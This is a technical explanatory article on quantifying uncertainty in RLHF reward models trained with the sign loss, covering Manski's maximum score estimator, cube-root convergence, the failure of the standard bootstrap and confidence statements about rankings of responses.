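# Quantifying uncertainty in reward models trained with non-smooth objectives

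## Reward models and the loss that counts ranking errors

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores an AI system's responses. Developers of language models use reward models to train for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the developers show annotators a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. One algorithm trains the reward model on many of these choices, and a second then adjusts the language model until it tends to produce high-scoring responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

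A reward model's scores are uncertain because they are learned from a finite number of choices made by people who disagree. The size of this uncertainty and how to measure it depend on the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. The usual loss is smooth, and standard statistical methods give error bars for its estimates. The sign loss instead counts the comparisons that the reward model ranks the wrong way. It can recover the average preferences of a divided population in cases where the usual loss cannot. But its estimates improve only at the cube-root rate (halving the error takes eight times the data), and the usual error bars are wrong for them.

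### From comparisons to a policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the data with a pair from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements about answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because positions change. The annotator prefers the second answer. The dataset records only the prompt, the two responses and one bit indicating which response was preferred.

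To get from bits to scores we need a model of how people choose. Let x stand for a response together with its prompt. In a random utility model, a person values x at u(x) + ξ, where ξ is noise, and picks whichever response has the higher noisy value. If the noise terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of choosing x1 over x2 is

P(x1 preferred to x2) = σ(u(x1) − u(x2)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

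This is the Bradley–Terry model, and σ is the logistic function. A utility difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better response, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model assumes that each response has one fixed true utility, and that the difference between an annotator's biases towards the two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every pair (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). A Gaussian distribution would give a different model, and the reasons for choosing the logistic one are fit and convenience.

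Write Y = 1 if the annotator chose the first response and Y = 0 otherwise. The cross-entropy loss of a reward model r is the average over comparisons of

−[Y·log σ(r(x1) − r(x2)) + (1 − Y)·log(1 − σ(r(x1) − r(x2)))].

Minimising it amounts to fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood.

The simplest useful reward model is linear, r(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of numbers (features) that a language model computes internally from the prompt and response, and θ is a list of weights. Each list has 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. Only differences between responses affect the choice, so the fit becomes a logistic regression of Y on the difference vector X = φ(x1) − φ(x2). The features are essential because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a typical response appears in a single comparison, so N responses come with only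 N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate score for each response. In practice developers usually train the whole network along with θ, but the linear case is the one for which theory gives clear answers.

Training then adjusts the policy, the language model that chooses responses, to maximise the expected learned reward r minus a penalty τ·KL. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy π_ref, the model it started as. Without the penalty, the policy would exploit errors in the learned reward. For each prompt, the optimal policy gives response x a probability proportional to π_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/τ).

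### When people disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared utility. Suppose instead that each person has their own utility function, and let ū(x) be the mean of these utilities. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) take ū as the target, on the utilitarian ground that it measures the population's welfare. They show that minimizing cross-entropy can fail to recover it even with unlimited data.

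One of their examples has two features and two equally large groups. The first group has weights (2, −1) and the second has (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0). If difference vectors follow a standard normal distribution, the cross-entropy fit points about 13 degrees away from (1, 0), and more data doesn't close the gap. This happens because, with normal data, the fit weights people by how unpredictable their choices are. Members of the first group have stronger preferences, so their choices are more predictable and they get a weight of about 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the second group.

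For a pair with difference vector (a, b), the share of people who choose the first response is ½σ(2a − b) + ½σ(b). This share exceeds one half exactly when a is positive, which is also when the first response has the higher average utility. The majority choice therefore ranks every pair correctly, whereas the likelihood fit misranks some. The sign estimator is based on this observation.

### The sign loss and what it recovers

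For n comparisons, the sign loss of a weight vector θ is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ (2Y − 1)·sign(X·θ).

The factor 2Y − 1 turns the choice into +1 or −1, and sign(X·θ) is +1 or −1 according to which response the reward model ranks higher. Each comparison where the two values agree lowers the sign loss L by 1/n, and each one where they disagree raises it by 1/n. L therefore equals twice the share of wrongly ranked comparisons, minus 1, so minimising L also minimises that share. The sign estimator is the reward model with the smallest sign loss.

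Under the symmetry assumption, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility. Write a person's utility as ū(x) + ε(x), where ū(x) is the average and ε(x) is that person's departure from it. The assumption is that departures in opposite directions are equally common. Let Δ = ū(x1) − ū(x2), and let E = ε(x1) − ε(x2) be the difference between a random person's departures on the two options. The probability that the person chooses x1 is g(Δ), where g(t) is the mean of σ(t + E) over people. The proof takes three steps.

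- The function g is strictly increasing, because σ is.
- By symmetry E and −E have the same distribution, so g(0) is the mean of σ(E) and also the mean of σ(−E). Since σ(−E) = 1 − σ(E), we get g(0) = 1 − g(0), and hence g(0) = ½.
- Therefore g(Δ) > ½ exactly when Δ > 0.

So the average utility ranks x1 above x2 exactly when more than half of people choose x1. (The argument uses very little about the logistic function. Any increasing curve with the same symmetry would do.)

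If a share p of people choose the first response in a pair, ranking the pair against the majority raises the expected loss by 2·|2p − 1| compared with ranking it with the majority. The average utility ū always agrees with the majority, so no reward model can have a lower expected loss, and any model with the same expected loss must rank essentially every pair the same way. Minimising the sign loss therefore recovers the ranking by average utility, given unlimited data and a class of reward models that contains ū.

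The proof needs the difference E to be symmetric, but Aouad and colleagues state a weaker assumption, that ε(x) is symmetric for each response x. For example, three equal groups could have departures of −1, 0 and 1 on x1, and 0, 1 and −1 on x2. The departures are symmetric for each response, but their differences are −1, −1 and 2. If x1 is better on average by 0.1, it still gets only 49% of choices. This problem doesn't arise in the linear model, where they assume that the whole weight vector is distributed symmetrically around its mean. That assumption covers the Gaussian mixed logit, a standard model of varied tastes in economics.

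A minority with strong preferences can violate the symmetry assumption. Suppose 70% of people like an option slightly (utility 1, against 0 for the alternative) and 30% hate it (utility −9). Its average utility is −2, but people still choose it about 51% of the time. Aouad and colleagues use a similar example to show how badly cross-entropy can go wrong. The sign loss fails in the same way because it follows the majority. In general, it estimates a majority ranking, which matches the ranking by average utility only under symmetry.

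The usual data also can't show whether symmetry holds. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) starts from an earlier result that the population average cannot, in general, be recovered from one comparison per person. Recovering it requires an assumption from outside the data, which here is symmetry.

Recovering θ itself requires one more condition. Two weight vectors rank a pair of responses differently only when the pair's difference vector falls in the wedge between their dividing lines (in higher dimensions, dividing planes). If no comparisons fall in that wedge, the data cannot distinguish the two weight vectors. Aouad and colleagues therefore assume that X has a positive density in a region around zero, where all the wedges meet, so that every wedge contains some comparisons. Real text is discrete, so this is an idealisation, but it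 may be harmless when the responses are varied enough.

Even then, the sign loss determines only the direction of θ. Doubling θ changes no sign, so the loss cannot be used to estimate its length or how strongly people prefer one response to another. This matters less for a linear reward, because doubling both the reward and τ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The direction therefore determines the set of optimal policies obtained by varying τ, which the developer has to choose anyway. A ranking is less useful for rewards in general. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, which is right if the task is to pick the best of several. But a policy with a KL penalty trades reward against distance from the reference policy, so the sizes of the differences in reward matter too.

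### An estimator from 1975

Econometricians have studied this estimator for half a century under another name. Manski (1975), in *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, introduced it for people choosing among options, and Manski (1985), in *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response*, developed the two-option version. The model is

Y = 1 if X·β + U ≥ 0, and Y = 0 otherwise,

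where U is unobserved noise with median zero given X. The maximum score estimator picks the b that maximises the average of y*·sign(X·b), with y* = +1 or −1 for the two choices. Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, give the formula in this form. Put a minus sign in front and it is the sign loss. The version in *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025), which restricts b to vectors of length one, matches the linear sign estimator term by term.

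To see that the preference model fits, let β be the average weight vector. Then U is the sum of X·(β_i − β), which is person i's departure from the average on this pair, and the difference of the two noise terms. Under the symmetry assumption, both parts are symmetric around zero, so U has median zero. Its spread varies from pair to pair because people agree about some features and disagree about others. Manski's condition allows this because it requires only that the noise have median zero, not that it have a known shape or a constant spread.

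The condition must hold given X, though, that is, among the people who judge a given pair. Aouad and colleagues draw people and pairs independently, so the condition follows from symmetry. If people write their own prompts, those who compare medical answers may differ systematically from those who compare poems, and then there is no single population to average over.

*Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice* (Komarova, 2026) shows that annotators' limited attention can move the dividing line between the better and worse response away from a choice probability of one half. If a tenth of annotators read only the first response and choose it, two equally good responses split 55 to 45 in favor of the first. Showing the responses in random order fixes this case, because each response comes first half of the time. It would not help if annotators' attention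 went to the longer response regardless of its position.

Manski's condition is weak, so the method can show only whether a choice probability is above or below one half, as *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) explains.

### Five comparisons in two dimensions

To see what the loss looks like, suppose there are two features, one for how detailed a response is and one for how warm it is. The loss does not depend on the length of θ, so we can describe θ by its angle, where 0° means that only detail counts and 90° means that only warmth counts.

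| Comparison | X (detail, warmth) | Y | Angles of θ that rank it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −90° to 90° |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | −26.6° to 153.4° |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 0 | −153.4° to 26.6° |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 0 | 45° to 225° |
| 5 | (1, 1) | 1 | −45° to 135° |

Each comparison splits the circle into a half where θ ranks the pair correctly and a half where it does not. The five splits cut the circle into ten arcs, and the loss is constant within each arc. Reversing θ reverses every ranking, so if θ makes k errors, −θ makes 5 − k. The losses on one half of the circle therefore determine those on the other.

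| Angle of θ | Errors | Sign loss |
|---|---|---|
| −45° to −26.6° | 2 | −0.2 |
| −26.6° to 26.6° | 1 | −0.6 |
| 26.6° to 45° | 2 | −0.2 |
| 45° to 90° | 1 | −0.6 |
| 90° to 135° | 2 | −0.2 |

No direction gets all five right. The minimum of one error occurs on two separate arcs that together cover more than a quarter of the circle, and every angle on them is an equally good estimate under the sign loss. Cross-entropy on the same five comparisons has a single minimiser, at about 23° with length about 1.8. Gradient-based training also cannot minimise the sign loss, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. Manski and Thompson dealt with this by searching around circles and taking the midpoint of a best arc, which here could be either 0° or 67.5°. In 1985, Manski acknowledged the ambiguity by defining the estimate as the whole set of maximisers, as Rosen and Ura (2019) recall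 in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*.

More data makes the arcs narrower, but more features make the problem much worse. Rosen and Ura quote a bound on the number of regions that n difference vectors can cut out in K dimensions, which is 2 times the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n − 1, j) for j from 0 to K − 1. With n = 5 and K = 2, the bound is ten, matching the ten arcs above. When n is no larger than K, the bound is 2^n, and linearly independent vectors reach it, with one region for every possible pattern of choices. So with 4,096 features and 4,096 comparisons whose difference vectors are linearly independent, some direction matches every choice the annotators made, even if they chose at random.

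In the two-dimensional example, consider a new pair with X = (−2, 3), where the first response is less detailed but warmer. Every direction on the arc around 0° ranks the second response higher, while every direction between 45° and 90° ranks the first one higher. The five comparisons don't determine which ranking is right, yet a developer who picks one angle and trains on it gets a policy that treats its ranking as certain. We therefore need to know how sure we can be of a learned ranking given the comparisons, and what a policy should do about pairs whose ranking they leave open.

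## Why the estimates converge slowly and the standard bootstrap fails

With unlimited data, the sign estimator finds the direction of average utility, but with n comparisons it is off by some angle δ. The typical size of δ depends on how fast the expected sign loss rises as the direction turns away from the true one, and on how much sampling noise can obscure that rise.

### Where the cube root comes from

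In a simple case with two features, the difference vectors X = (a, b) follow a standard normal distribution and everyone has the same weights (1, 0). The Bradley–Terry model then holds exactly, people choose the first response with probability σ(a), and the true direction is 0°. Suppose we turn the direction by a small angle δ in radians (0.1 radians is 5.7°).

1. The dividing line turns by δ too, so the new direction reverses the ranking of every pair that lies between the old line and the new one. These pairs fill two opposite wedges of angle δ, which hold a share δ/π of all pairs. For δ = 0.1 that is about 3%.
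2. All of these pairs are close to ties. Inside the wedges |a| is at most about δ|b|, and the choice probability differs from one half by only about |a|/4. The cost of ranking such a pair against the majority, 2·|2p − 1|, is therefore about |a|. So a share of pairs proportional to δ each costs an amount proportional to δ, and the expected loss rises like δ². In this example the rise is about 0.2δ².
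3. In a sample, the two directions' losses differ only because of the pairs in the wedges, and there are about nδ/π of those. Each one moves the difference up or down by 2/n. Since the pair is nearly a tie, whether it moves up or down is nearly a coin flip. The sum of m coin flips has a standard deviation proportional to √m, so the noise in the difference is about (2/n)·√(nδ/π), or 1.13·√(δ/n).
4. At small angles the noise wins, because √δ shrinks more slowly than δ². With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the expected loss rises by 0.002 while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.011, so the sample can't tell the two directions apart. The rise catches up with the noise when 0.2δ² = 1.13·√(δ/n), which gives δ = (32/n)^(1/3).

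For 1,000 comparisons, this is about 18°. The constant 32 is specific to the example, but the exponent depends only on the two powers of δ.

Aouad and colleagues prove a bound of this form for any number of features d. With high probability, once n is large enough for the estimate to be roughly right, the angle is at most a constant times ((d − 1 + a slowly growing logarithm)/n)^(1/3), plus a smaller term. Two assumptions keep the loss from being too flat near the truth. The first is the earlier condition that X has enough density near zero. The second is that, in any direction, some people's weights differ little from the average. Without the second, everyone might hold views so strong that a small change in average utility would barely change the vote.

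The bound's explicit dependence on d is mild, but its constant also depends on d, on the density of X near zero and on how people's tastes vary. The bound establishes the convergence rate but is not useful as an error bar for a reward model with 4,096 features.

Disagreement among people makes the constant worse. In the earlier example with two equal groups, whose weights (2, −1) and (0, 1) average to (1, 0), the same calculation gives a rise of about 0.115δ² instead of 0.2δ². The noise is unchanged, so the sign estimator needs about three times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. (That population actually violates the condition on departures, which is therefore sufficient but not necessary.)

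### The limit distribution

*Cube Root Asymptotics* (Kim and Pollard, 1990) turns this balance into a limit theorem that covers the maximum score estimator. In the two-feature example, setting δ = s·n^(−1/3) and multiplying the difference in losses by n^(2/3) makes the expected rise 0.2s² and the noise variance (4/π)·|s|. Neither depends on n, so the rescaled problem looks the same at every large n.

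As s moves away from zero, the direction sweeps across more and more pairs, and each adds an almost fair step up or down. The noise is therefore a random walk, and as n grows its steps become smaller and more numerous until it approaches Brownian motion, the standard model of a continuous random path. The rescaled error of the estimate converges to the value of s that maximises

G(s) − 0.2s²,

where G is a Brownian motion that starts at zero and runs in both directions with variance (4/π)·|s|. With more features, s becomes a vector, G becomes a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly normal), and 0.2s² becomes a general quadratic.

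A smooth loss makes the maximisation much simpler. Close to the truth, its noise is nearly a straight line g·s with a normally distributed slope g. The maximum of g·s − 0.2s² is at s = g/0.4, a multiple of a normal variable, so the error is normal. A Brownian path, by contrast, has no slope anywhere, and where it rises highest relative to the parabola depends on the whole path, which no single normal variable can summarise.

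After rescaling, the location of the maximum in the two-feature case follows Chernoff's distribution, the distribution of the s that maximises W(s) − s² for a standard Brownian motion W. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a person's chance of choosing an option rises with how often and how intensely they chose it before. Its estimator assumes only that the chance never falls, and its error shrinks at the cube-root rate, also with Chernoff's distribution as its limit.

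The scale of this distribution is a bigger obstacle to error bars than its shape. About 95% of Chernoff's distribution lies within 1.00 of zero, close to the 1.01 for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The scale depends on two constants, which we knew in the example (0.2 and 4/π). In practice they are unknown, and they depend on how densely the pairs lie around the dividing line and how fast choice probabilities change there. Sadhukhan and colleagues avoid intervals based directly on the limit because these would require estimating a slope and a density.

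With more features, the limit distribution depends on an unknown function. Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2020), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics*, contrast this with the normal case, where the limit distribution depends only on one finite matrix. They conclude that resampling is the most attractive way to approximate the non-normal distribution.

### What the slower rate costs

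Making the estimates ten times more accurate requires 100 times as many comparisons at the root-n rate and 1,000 times as many at the cube-root rate. For the example where everyone has weights (1, 0), the table shows the angle within which 95% of estimates fall, calculated from the large-sample formulas.

| Comparisons | Sign loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18° | 7.8° |
| 8,000 | 9.1° | 2.8° |
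| 64,000 | 4.5° | 1.0° |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8° | 0.25° |

Cross-entropy needs about 19,000 comparisons to reach the accuracy that the sign loss reaches with a million. The example favors cross-entropy because everyone in it agrees, so cross-entropy has no bias. Disagreement can introduce a bias that more data does not remove.

Part of the slowness comes from the weak assumptions and would remain with a better estimator. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound by the econometrician Joel Horowitz. Under Manski's median condition, no estimator can guarantee a rate better than n^(−s/(2s+1)), where s is now the number of times the distribution of the noise given X can be differentiated. With s = 1 this is the cube-root rate. Faster estimators need stronger assumptions. The sign estimator is still faster than methods that try to learn the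 full distribution of people's tastes. Aouad and colleagues put the rates of those methods at around n^(−1/d), which with thousands of features means almost no improvement as n grows.

### Jumps and kinks

In *The ET Interview* (Lee, 2024), Horowitz attributes both the slow convergence rate and the complicated limiting distribution to the maximum score objective being a sum of indicator functions, which jump between 0 and 1. Most non-smooth losses that have kinks but no jumps don't cause these problems.

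The hinge loss has a corner but no jump. For a comparison with difference vector X, it equals max(0, 1 − (2Y − 1)·X·θ), which falls in a straight line until the reward model ranks the pair correctly by a difference of 1, then stays at zero. Absolute error, |y − θ|, also has a corner, at θ = y, and minimising its average over a sample gives the sample median.

If we move θ by δ, each comparison's hinge loss changes by at most a constant times δ, because its slope is bounded. The average change over n comparisons has noise of order δ/√n. The expected loss averages over many corners at different places, so it is usually smooth and rises like δ² from its minimum. The rise and the noise balance when δ² = δ/√n, which gives δ = n^(−1/2), the root-n rate.

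The sign loss changes for far fewer comparisons than a kinked loss does, but each change is full size, so the noise is larger. Ignoring constants, at δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000 the noise is 0.0001 for a kinked loss and 0.001 for the sign loss. The corners of a kinked loss make the noise slightly nonlinear in δ, but they affect only a share of comparisons proportional to δ, each by at most an amount proportional to δ. The nonlinear part is therefore of order δ·√(δ/n), which becomes negligible relative to δ/√n as δ shrinks, so the noise is effectively linear and the limiting distribution is normal.

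This argument holds only if the expected loss is curved at a unique minimum, which a kinked loss doesn't guarantee. The root-n theorem of Liu, Liu and colleagues excludes the hinge loss because that loss is linear in places. They also cite a two-step estimator that uses another kinked function, max(0, t), and converges more slowly than root-n. Even if minimising the hinge loss gives fast convergence, the estimates may converge to a direction other than that of average utility.

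### Near-tied comparisons

The derivation of the cube root assumed that the share of pairs within a small utility difference t of a tie is proportional to t. This is usually true, but it can fail if a developer filters out close calls or chooses pairs that are hard to separate. If the share is instead proportional to t^m, a turn of δ reverses a share δ^m of the pairs, the expected loss rises like δ^(m+1), and the noise is √(δ^m/n). Balancing the two gives δ = n^(−1/(m+2)), and the share of wrongly ranked pairs is δ^m.

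| m | Near-ties | Error in direction | Share of pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | many | n^(−0.40) | n^(−0.20) |
| 1 | ordinary | n^(−0.33) | n^(−0.33) |
| 2 | few | n^(−0.25) | n^(−0.50) |
| 4 | very few | n^(−0.17) | n^(−0.67) |

Clear-cut comparisons make the direction harder to estimate but the pairs easier to rank. Only pairs near the dividing line help locate it, and when there are few of them, its exact position affects few rankings. In the extreme case, where every pair has a clear winner, a range of directions ranks all the training pairs correctly. This is harmless if the policy will face the same sort of pairs. But a policy that starts producing responses that differ in new ways will meet pairs that these directions rank differently, and the training data don't determine which ranking is correct.

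Recent theory of reward modelling expresses the favourable case as a margin condition. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) assume that the share of prompts whose best response beats another response with probability at most ½ + t is at most proportional to t^(α/(1−α)). Here α lies between 0 and 1, and larger values mean clearer preferences. They show that the regret, which is the true reward lost by always picking the response with the highest learned reward, is at most a constant times e^(1/(3−2α)), where e is the mean squared error of the learned reward. Without the condition, the bound is a constant times e^(1/3).

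Their comparison overstates the gain. The regret from picking the wrong response is at most the sum of the reward model's errors on the two responses, so even without a margin condition it is at most a constant times e^(1/2). The condition therefore improves on this bound only when α exceeds ½, which means near-ties must be rarer than in the table's ordinary case, where α = ½ and their share is proportional to t. These bounds also apply to regret for a given error in the reward, so they don't imply that the sign estimator converges to its direction any faster.

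One experimental result fits the other half of the table. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) allowed ties as training labels and varied the proportion of tied pairs while keeping the number of samples fixed. Including a certain proportion of ties improved the reward model. A tie label directly indicates that a pair is close to the dividing line, so it is more informative than a label from an annotator who had to pick a side on a near-tie. The experiment used cross-entropy, so it is only indirect evidence about the sign loss.

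### Resampling a rugged loss

For smooth losses, the standard bootstrap works well without requiring the unknown constants or a formula for the limit distribution. It draws n comparisons with replacement from the n in the dataset, so some appear several times and about 37% not at all. It refits the estimator on this resample and repeats the procedure, perhaps 2,000 times. The spread of the refitted estimates around the original one then estimates the spread of the original around the truth.

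*On the Bootstrap of the Maximum Score Estimator* (Abrevaya and Huang, 2005) showed that the standard bootstrap distribution does not approach the true distribution of the maximum score estimator's error, even as n grows without limit. The paper's theory extends to other estimators that converge at the cube-root rate.

In the five-comparison example from the previous section, directions on the arc around 0° misrank only comparison 4, and directions between 45° and 90° misrank only comparison 3. In nearly every resample, the refitted estimate lands on the first arc if comparison 3 appears more often than comparison 4, and on the second if it appears less often. If the two appear equally often, the arcs tie. Resampling changes the number of misrankings on each arc, but it doesn't show where the best arcs would have been in a different sample.

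More data doesn't fix the bootstrap. The estimator's true error comes from sampling noise added to the expected loss, which rises smoothly from its minimum. The bootstrap treats the original sample as the population, so resampling reproduces the noise correctly but adds it to the *empirical* loss, which is a step function. Each step is tiny when n is large, but over distances of order n^(−1/3) the steps add up to bumps as large as the rise in the expected loss, because the cube-root rate is set by the distance at which the noise and the rise are equal.

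Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2017), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators*, work out what that surface looks like. Let S be the original estimate's rescaled error, let G be the original sample's noise, and measure s from the estimate. For a single parameter, the true problem adds noise to −½Vs², where V is the curvature of the expected loss. The bootstrap adds it to

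−½Vs² − V·S·s + G(S + s) − G(S).

The term −V·S·s appears because the estimate isn't exactly at the top of the true parabola. The last two terms give the change in the original sample's noise between the estimate and a point s away from it. With a smooth loss, G is a straight line g·s and the estimate's error is S = g/V, so G(S + s) − G(S) = g·s = V·S·s. This cancels the −V·S·s term and leaves the correct parabola. With the sign loss, G is a jagged path, so the terms don't cancel.

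Cattaneo and colleagues argue heuristically that the standard bootstrap can work only if the estimator's limit distribution is normal. The slow rate is therefore not the cause of the failure, and they call it "a bit of a 'red herring'". A kinked loss usually still gives a normal limit and a valid bootstrap, because its noise is close enough to linear for the cancellation to occur.

Abrevaya and Huang thought that the bootstrap distribution is wrong in a predictable way for some estimators of a single parameter, and that a simple correction would make it usable. Patra, Seijo and Sen (2018) dispute this in *A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator*. They cite a proof that the bootstrap distribution of a related cube-root estimator, for a decreasing density, does not converge to any limit as the sample grows, and they expect the same of the maximum score estimator. The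 formula above supports them. Its extra terms contain S and G, which depend on the particular sample and do not vanish as n grows, so two researchers with equally large samples would get different bootstrap distributions.

### How far coverage falls short

Cattaneo and colleagues (2020) measured the standard bootstrap's failure in simulations with one free parameter. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 choices under each of three noise distributions. The bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value in only 62.5%, 64.7% and 65.4% of the datasets.

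A valid method in the same simulations, with coverage between 94% and 96%, gave intervals that were on average only 8% to 14% longer than these. A correctly placed interval that was too short by that much would still cover the truth more than 90% of the time. Most of the shortfall in coverage must therefore come from intervals that are in the wrong place, or much too short for the particular sample, so lengthening them all by a fixed factor close to 1 would not fix it.

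Patra and colleagues simulated datasets of different sizes, with two features and noise that depended on X. The table gives the coverage of their nominal 95% intervals for the first weight, with each entry based on 1,000 datasets.

| Comparisons | Normal noise | Student's t noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 66% |
| 200 | 75% | 70% |
| 500 | 75% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 72% |
| 2,000 | 71% | 74% |
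| 5,000 | 71% | 70% |

Coverage doesn't improve down the columns, as it would if the approximation were merely slow to become accurate. It is also lower with more features. With 10,000 observations, coverage was 69% for three features, 66% for four and for five, and 52% for six. Computing a single bootstrap interval with six features took 23 hours using unoptimised code. Nobody has published such a test with thousands of features, but the trend gives no reason to expect better coverage.

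### Ensembles of reward models

To measure uncertainty, developers often train an ensemble of reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the reward is unreliable. If each model trains on its own resample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the original dataset, the ensemble is the standard bootstrap with few repetitions.

The standard bootstrap is sound for a linear reward on fixed features trained with cross-entropy. The spread of a large enough ensemble estimates the sampling error around the direction that minimizes expected cross-entropy, though it doesn't capture any gap between that direction and average utility. If the sign loss replaces cross-entropy with nothing else changed, the spread no longer estimates the sampling error. Adding ensemble members doesn't help, because it only approximates the wrong distribution more precisely.

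This argument doesn't cover two common variations. Some ensembles train every member on the same comparisons and vary only the random starting point. The spread among members then reflects the training procedure and doesn't estimate sampling error under any loss. Others might train on a smoothed version of the sign loss, as Aouad and colleagues do, and whether the bootstrap then works depends on how closely the smooth curve follows the jump. For the sign loss itself, valid resampling has to change either how it draws the data or the function it minimises on each draw.

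## What a confidence statement about a ranking asserts

A 95% confidence region for the reward direction is a set of directions, computed from the data, that contains the true direction in 95% of datasets. Developers usually want to know which of two responses is better rather than the direction itself, so we need to turn the region into statements about how responses rank.

### Decided and undecided pairs

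Call a pair of responses decided if every direction in the region ranks it the same way, and undecided otherwise. Suppose the reward depends only on detail and warmth, the estimated direction is 30°, and the region runs from 20° to 40°. Four responses to the same prompt then get these scores:

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Score at 20° | Score at 30° | Score at 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 3.76 | 3.46 | 3.06 |
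| B | 2 | 3 | 2.91 | 3.23 | 3.46 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| D | 2 | −0.5 | 1.71 | 1.48 | 1.21 |

A and B outscore C and D at every angle in the region, which decides four of the six pairs. The other two pairs, A with B and C with D, are undecided because both change order at 33.7°, which lies inside the region. The only possible rankings are therefore A, B, D, C below that angle and B, A, C, D above it. A list of decided and undecided pairs would allow four rankings, so it contains less information than the region.

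If the region contains the true direction, it ranks every decided pair correctly. The 95% therefore applies to all the decided pairs together: in at least 95% of datasets, none of them is wrong. (For the sign loss, "correct" means in agreement with average utility, provided the symmetry assumption holds.)

### How many pairs stay undecided

Suppose the region extends w degrees on either side of the estimate, and difference vectors are spread evenly over all directions. A direction scores two responses equally when it is perpendicular to their difference vector, so a pair is undecided when its difference vector lies within w degrees of a right angle to the estimate. These vectors fill two arcs of 2w degrees each, which is 4w/360 = w/90 of the circle. If w is 10, about 11% of pairs are undecided.

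In the earlier example where everyone has the same weights, 95% of sign-loss estimates fall within 18° of the truth with 1,000 comparisons and within 1.8° with a million. Regions of those widths would leave 20% and 2% of pairs undecided.

The derivation of the cube-root rate used the related fact that two directions separated by an angle α disagree on a fraction α/180° of pairs. The two ends of the region are an angle of 2w apart, and in two dimensions they disagree on exactly the undecided pairs.

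With more features, the identity for two directions still holds, but the undecided share grows quickly. For a region that contains every direction within 10° of the estimate, it is:

| Features | Undecided pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 4,096 | practically all |

In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every pair's difference vector is almost perpendicular to the estimate, so a small turn of the estimate can reverse the pair's ranking. With 4,096 features, even a region of 1° leaves 74% of pairs undecided. Yet any single direction 10° from the estimate ranks only 5.6% of pairs differently. Different directions at that angle reverse different pairs, and together they reverse almost all of them. Calling a pair undecided therefore does not mean that the estimate probably ranks it incorrectly.

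Real features are not spread evenly across all directions. In an experiment by Aouad and colleagues with 200 simulated people and 2,880 features from the language model gpt-oss-20b, the cross-entropy fit was about 63° from the true average direction but ordered only about 13% of pairs differently. The sign estimator was off by 41° and ordered fewer than 8% differently. If the features were spread evenly, the identity would give 35% for the cross-entropy fit and 23% for the sign estimator.

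The gap arises because responses vary much more along some combinations of features than along others, and an error in a direction where they hardly vary reverses few rankings. Suppose warmth varies only a fifth as much as detail, and both are normally distributed. Directions at 0° and 45° then disagree on 6% of pairs, compared with 25% if both features varied equally. But directions at 45° and 90° disagree on 44%, so unequal variation can raise disagreement as well as lower it. An angle alone is therefore a poor guide to how many pairs are undecided, and a developer should count them among the responses that matter.

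### One pair, all pairs, and the pair that looks best

The weakest useful guarantee covers one pair chosen before looking at the data. A stronger one covers many pairs at once, and its intervals widen as the number of pairs grows. The table gives the half-width, in standard errors, of 95% intervals for reward differences when the estimator's errors are normally distributed.

| Pairs the guarantee must cover | Half-width |
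|---|---|
| One pair, chosen in advance | 1.96 |
| 50 responses, each against one reference response | 3.3 |
| All 1,225 pairs among 50 responses | 4.1 |
| Every conceivable pair, with 4,096 features | 65 |

The two middle rows use the Bonferroni correction, which splits the 5% chance of error equally among the pairs. The last row uses a region for the whole weight vector. The resulting width is huge, for the same reason that almost every pair was undecided above. This is a good reason to cover only the responses being compared when their list is fixed.

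Developers usually examine the response with the highest estimated reward most closely, but a guarantee for a pair chosen in advance doesn't cover it. Suppose a developer compares m responses with a reference response, and all of them are exactly as good as the reference. Each estimated difference has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, and the developer declares a response better if its estimate exceeds 1.96. For a response named in advance, the developer wrongly declares it better 2.5% of the time. For the highest-scoring response, the developer makes this error whenever any of the m estimates exceeds 1.96. The probability of this is 1 − 0.975^m, which is 5% for two responses, 22% for ten and 72% for fifty.

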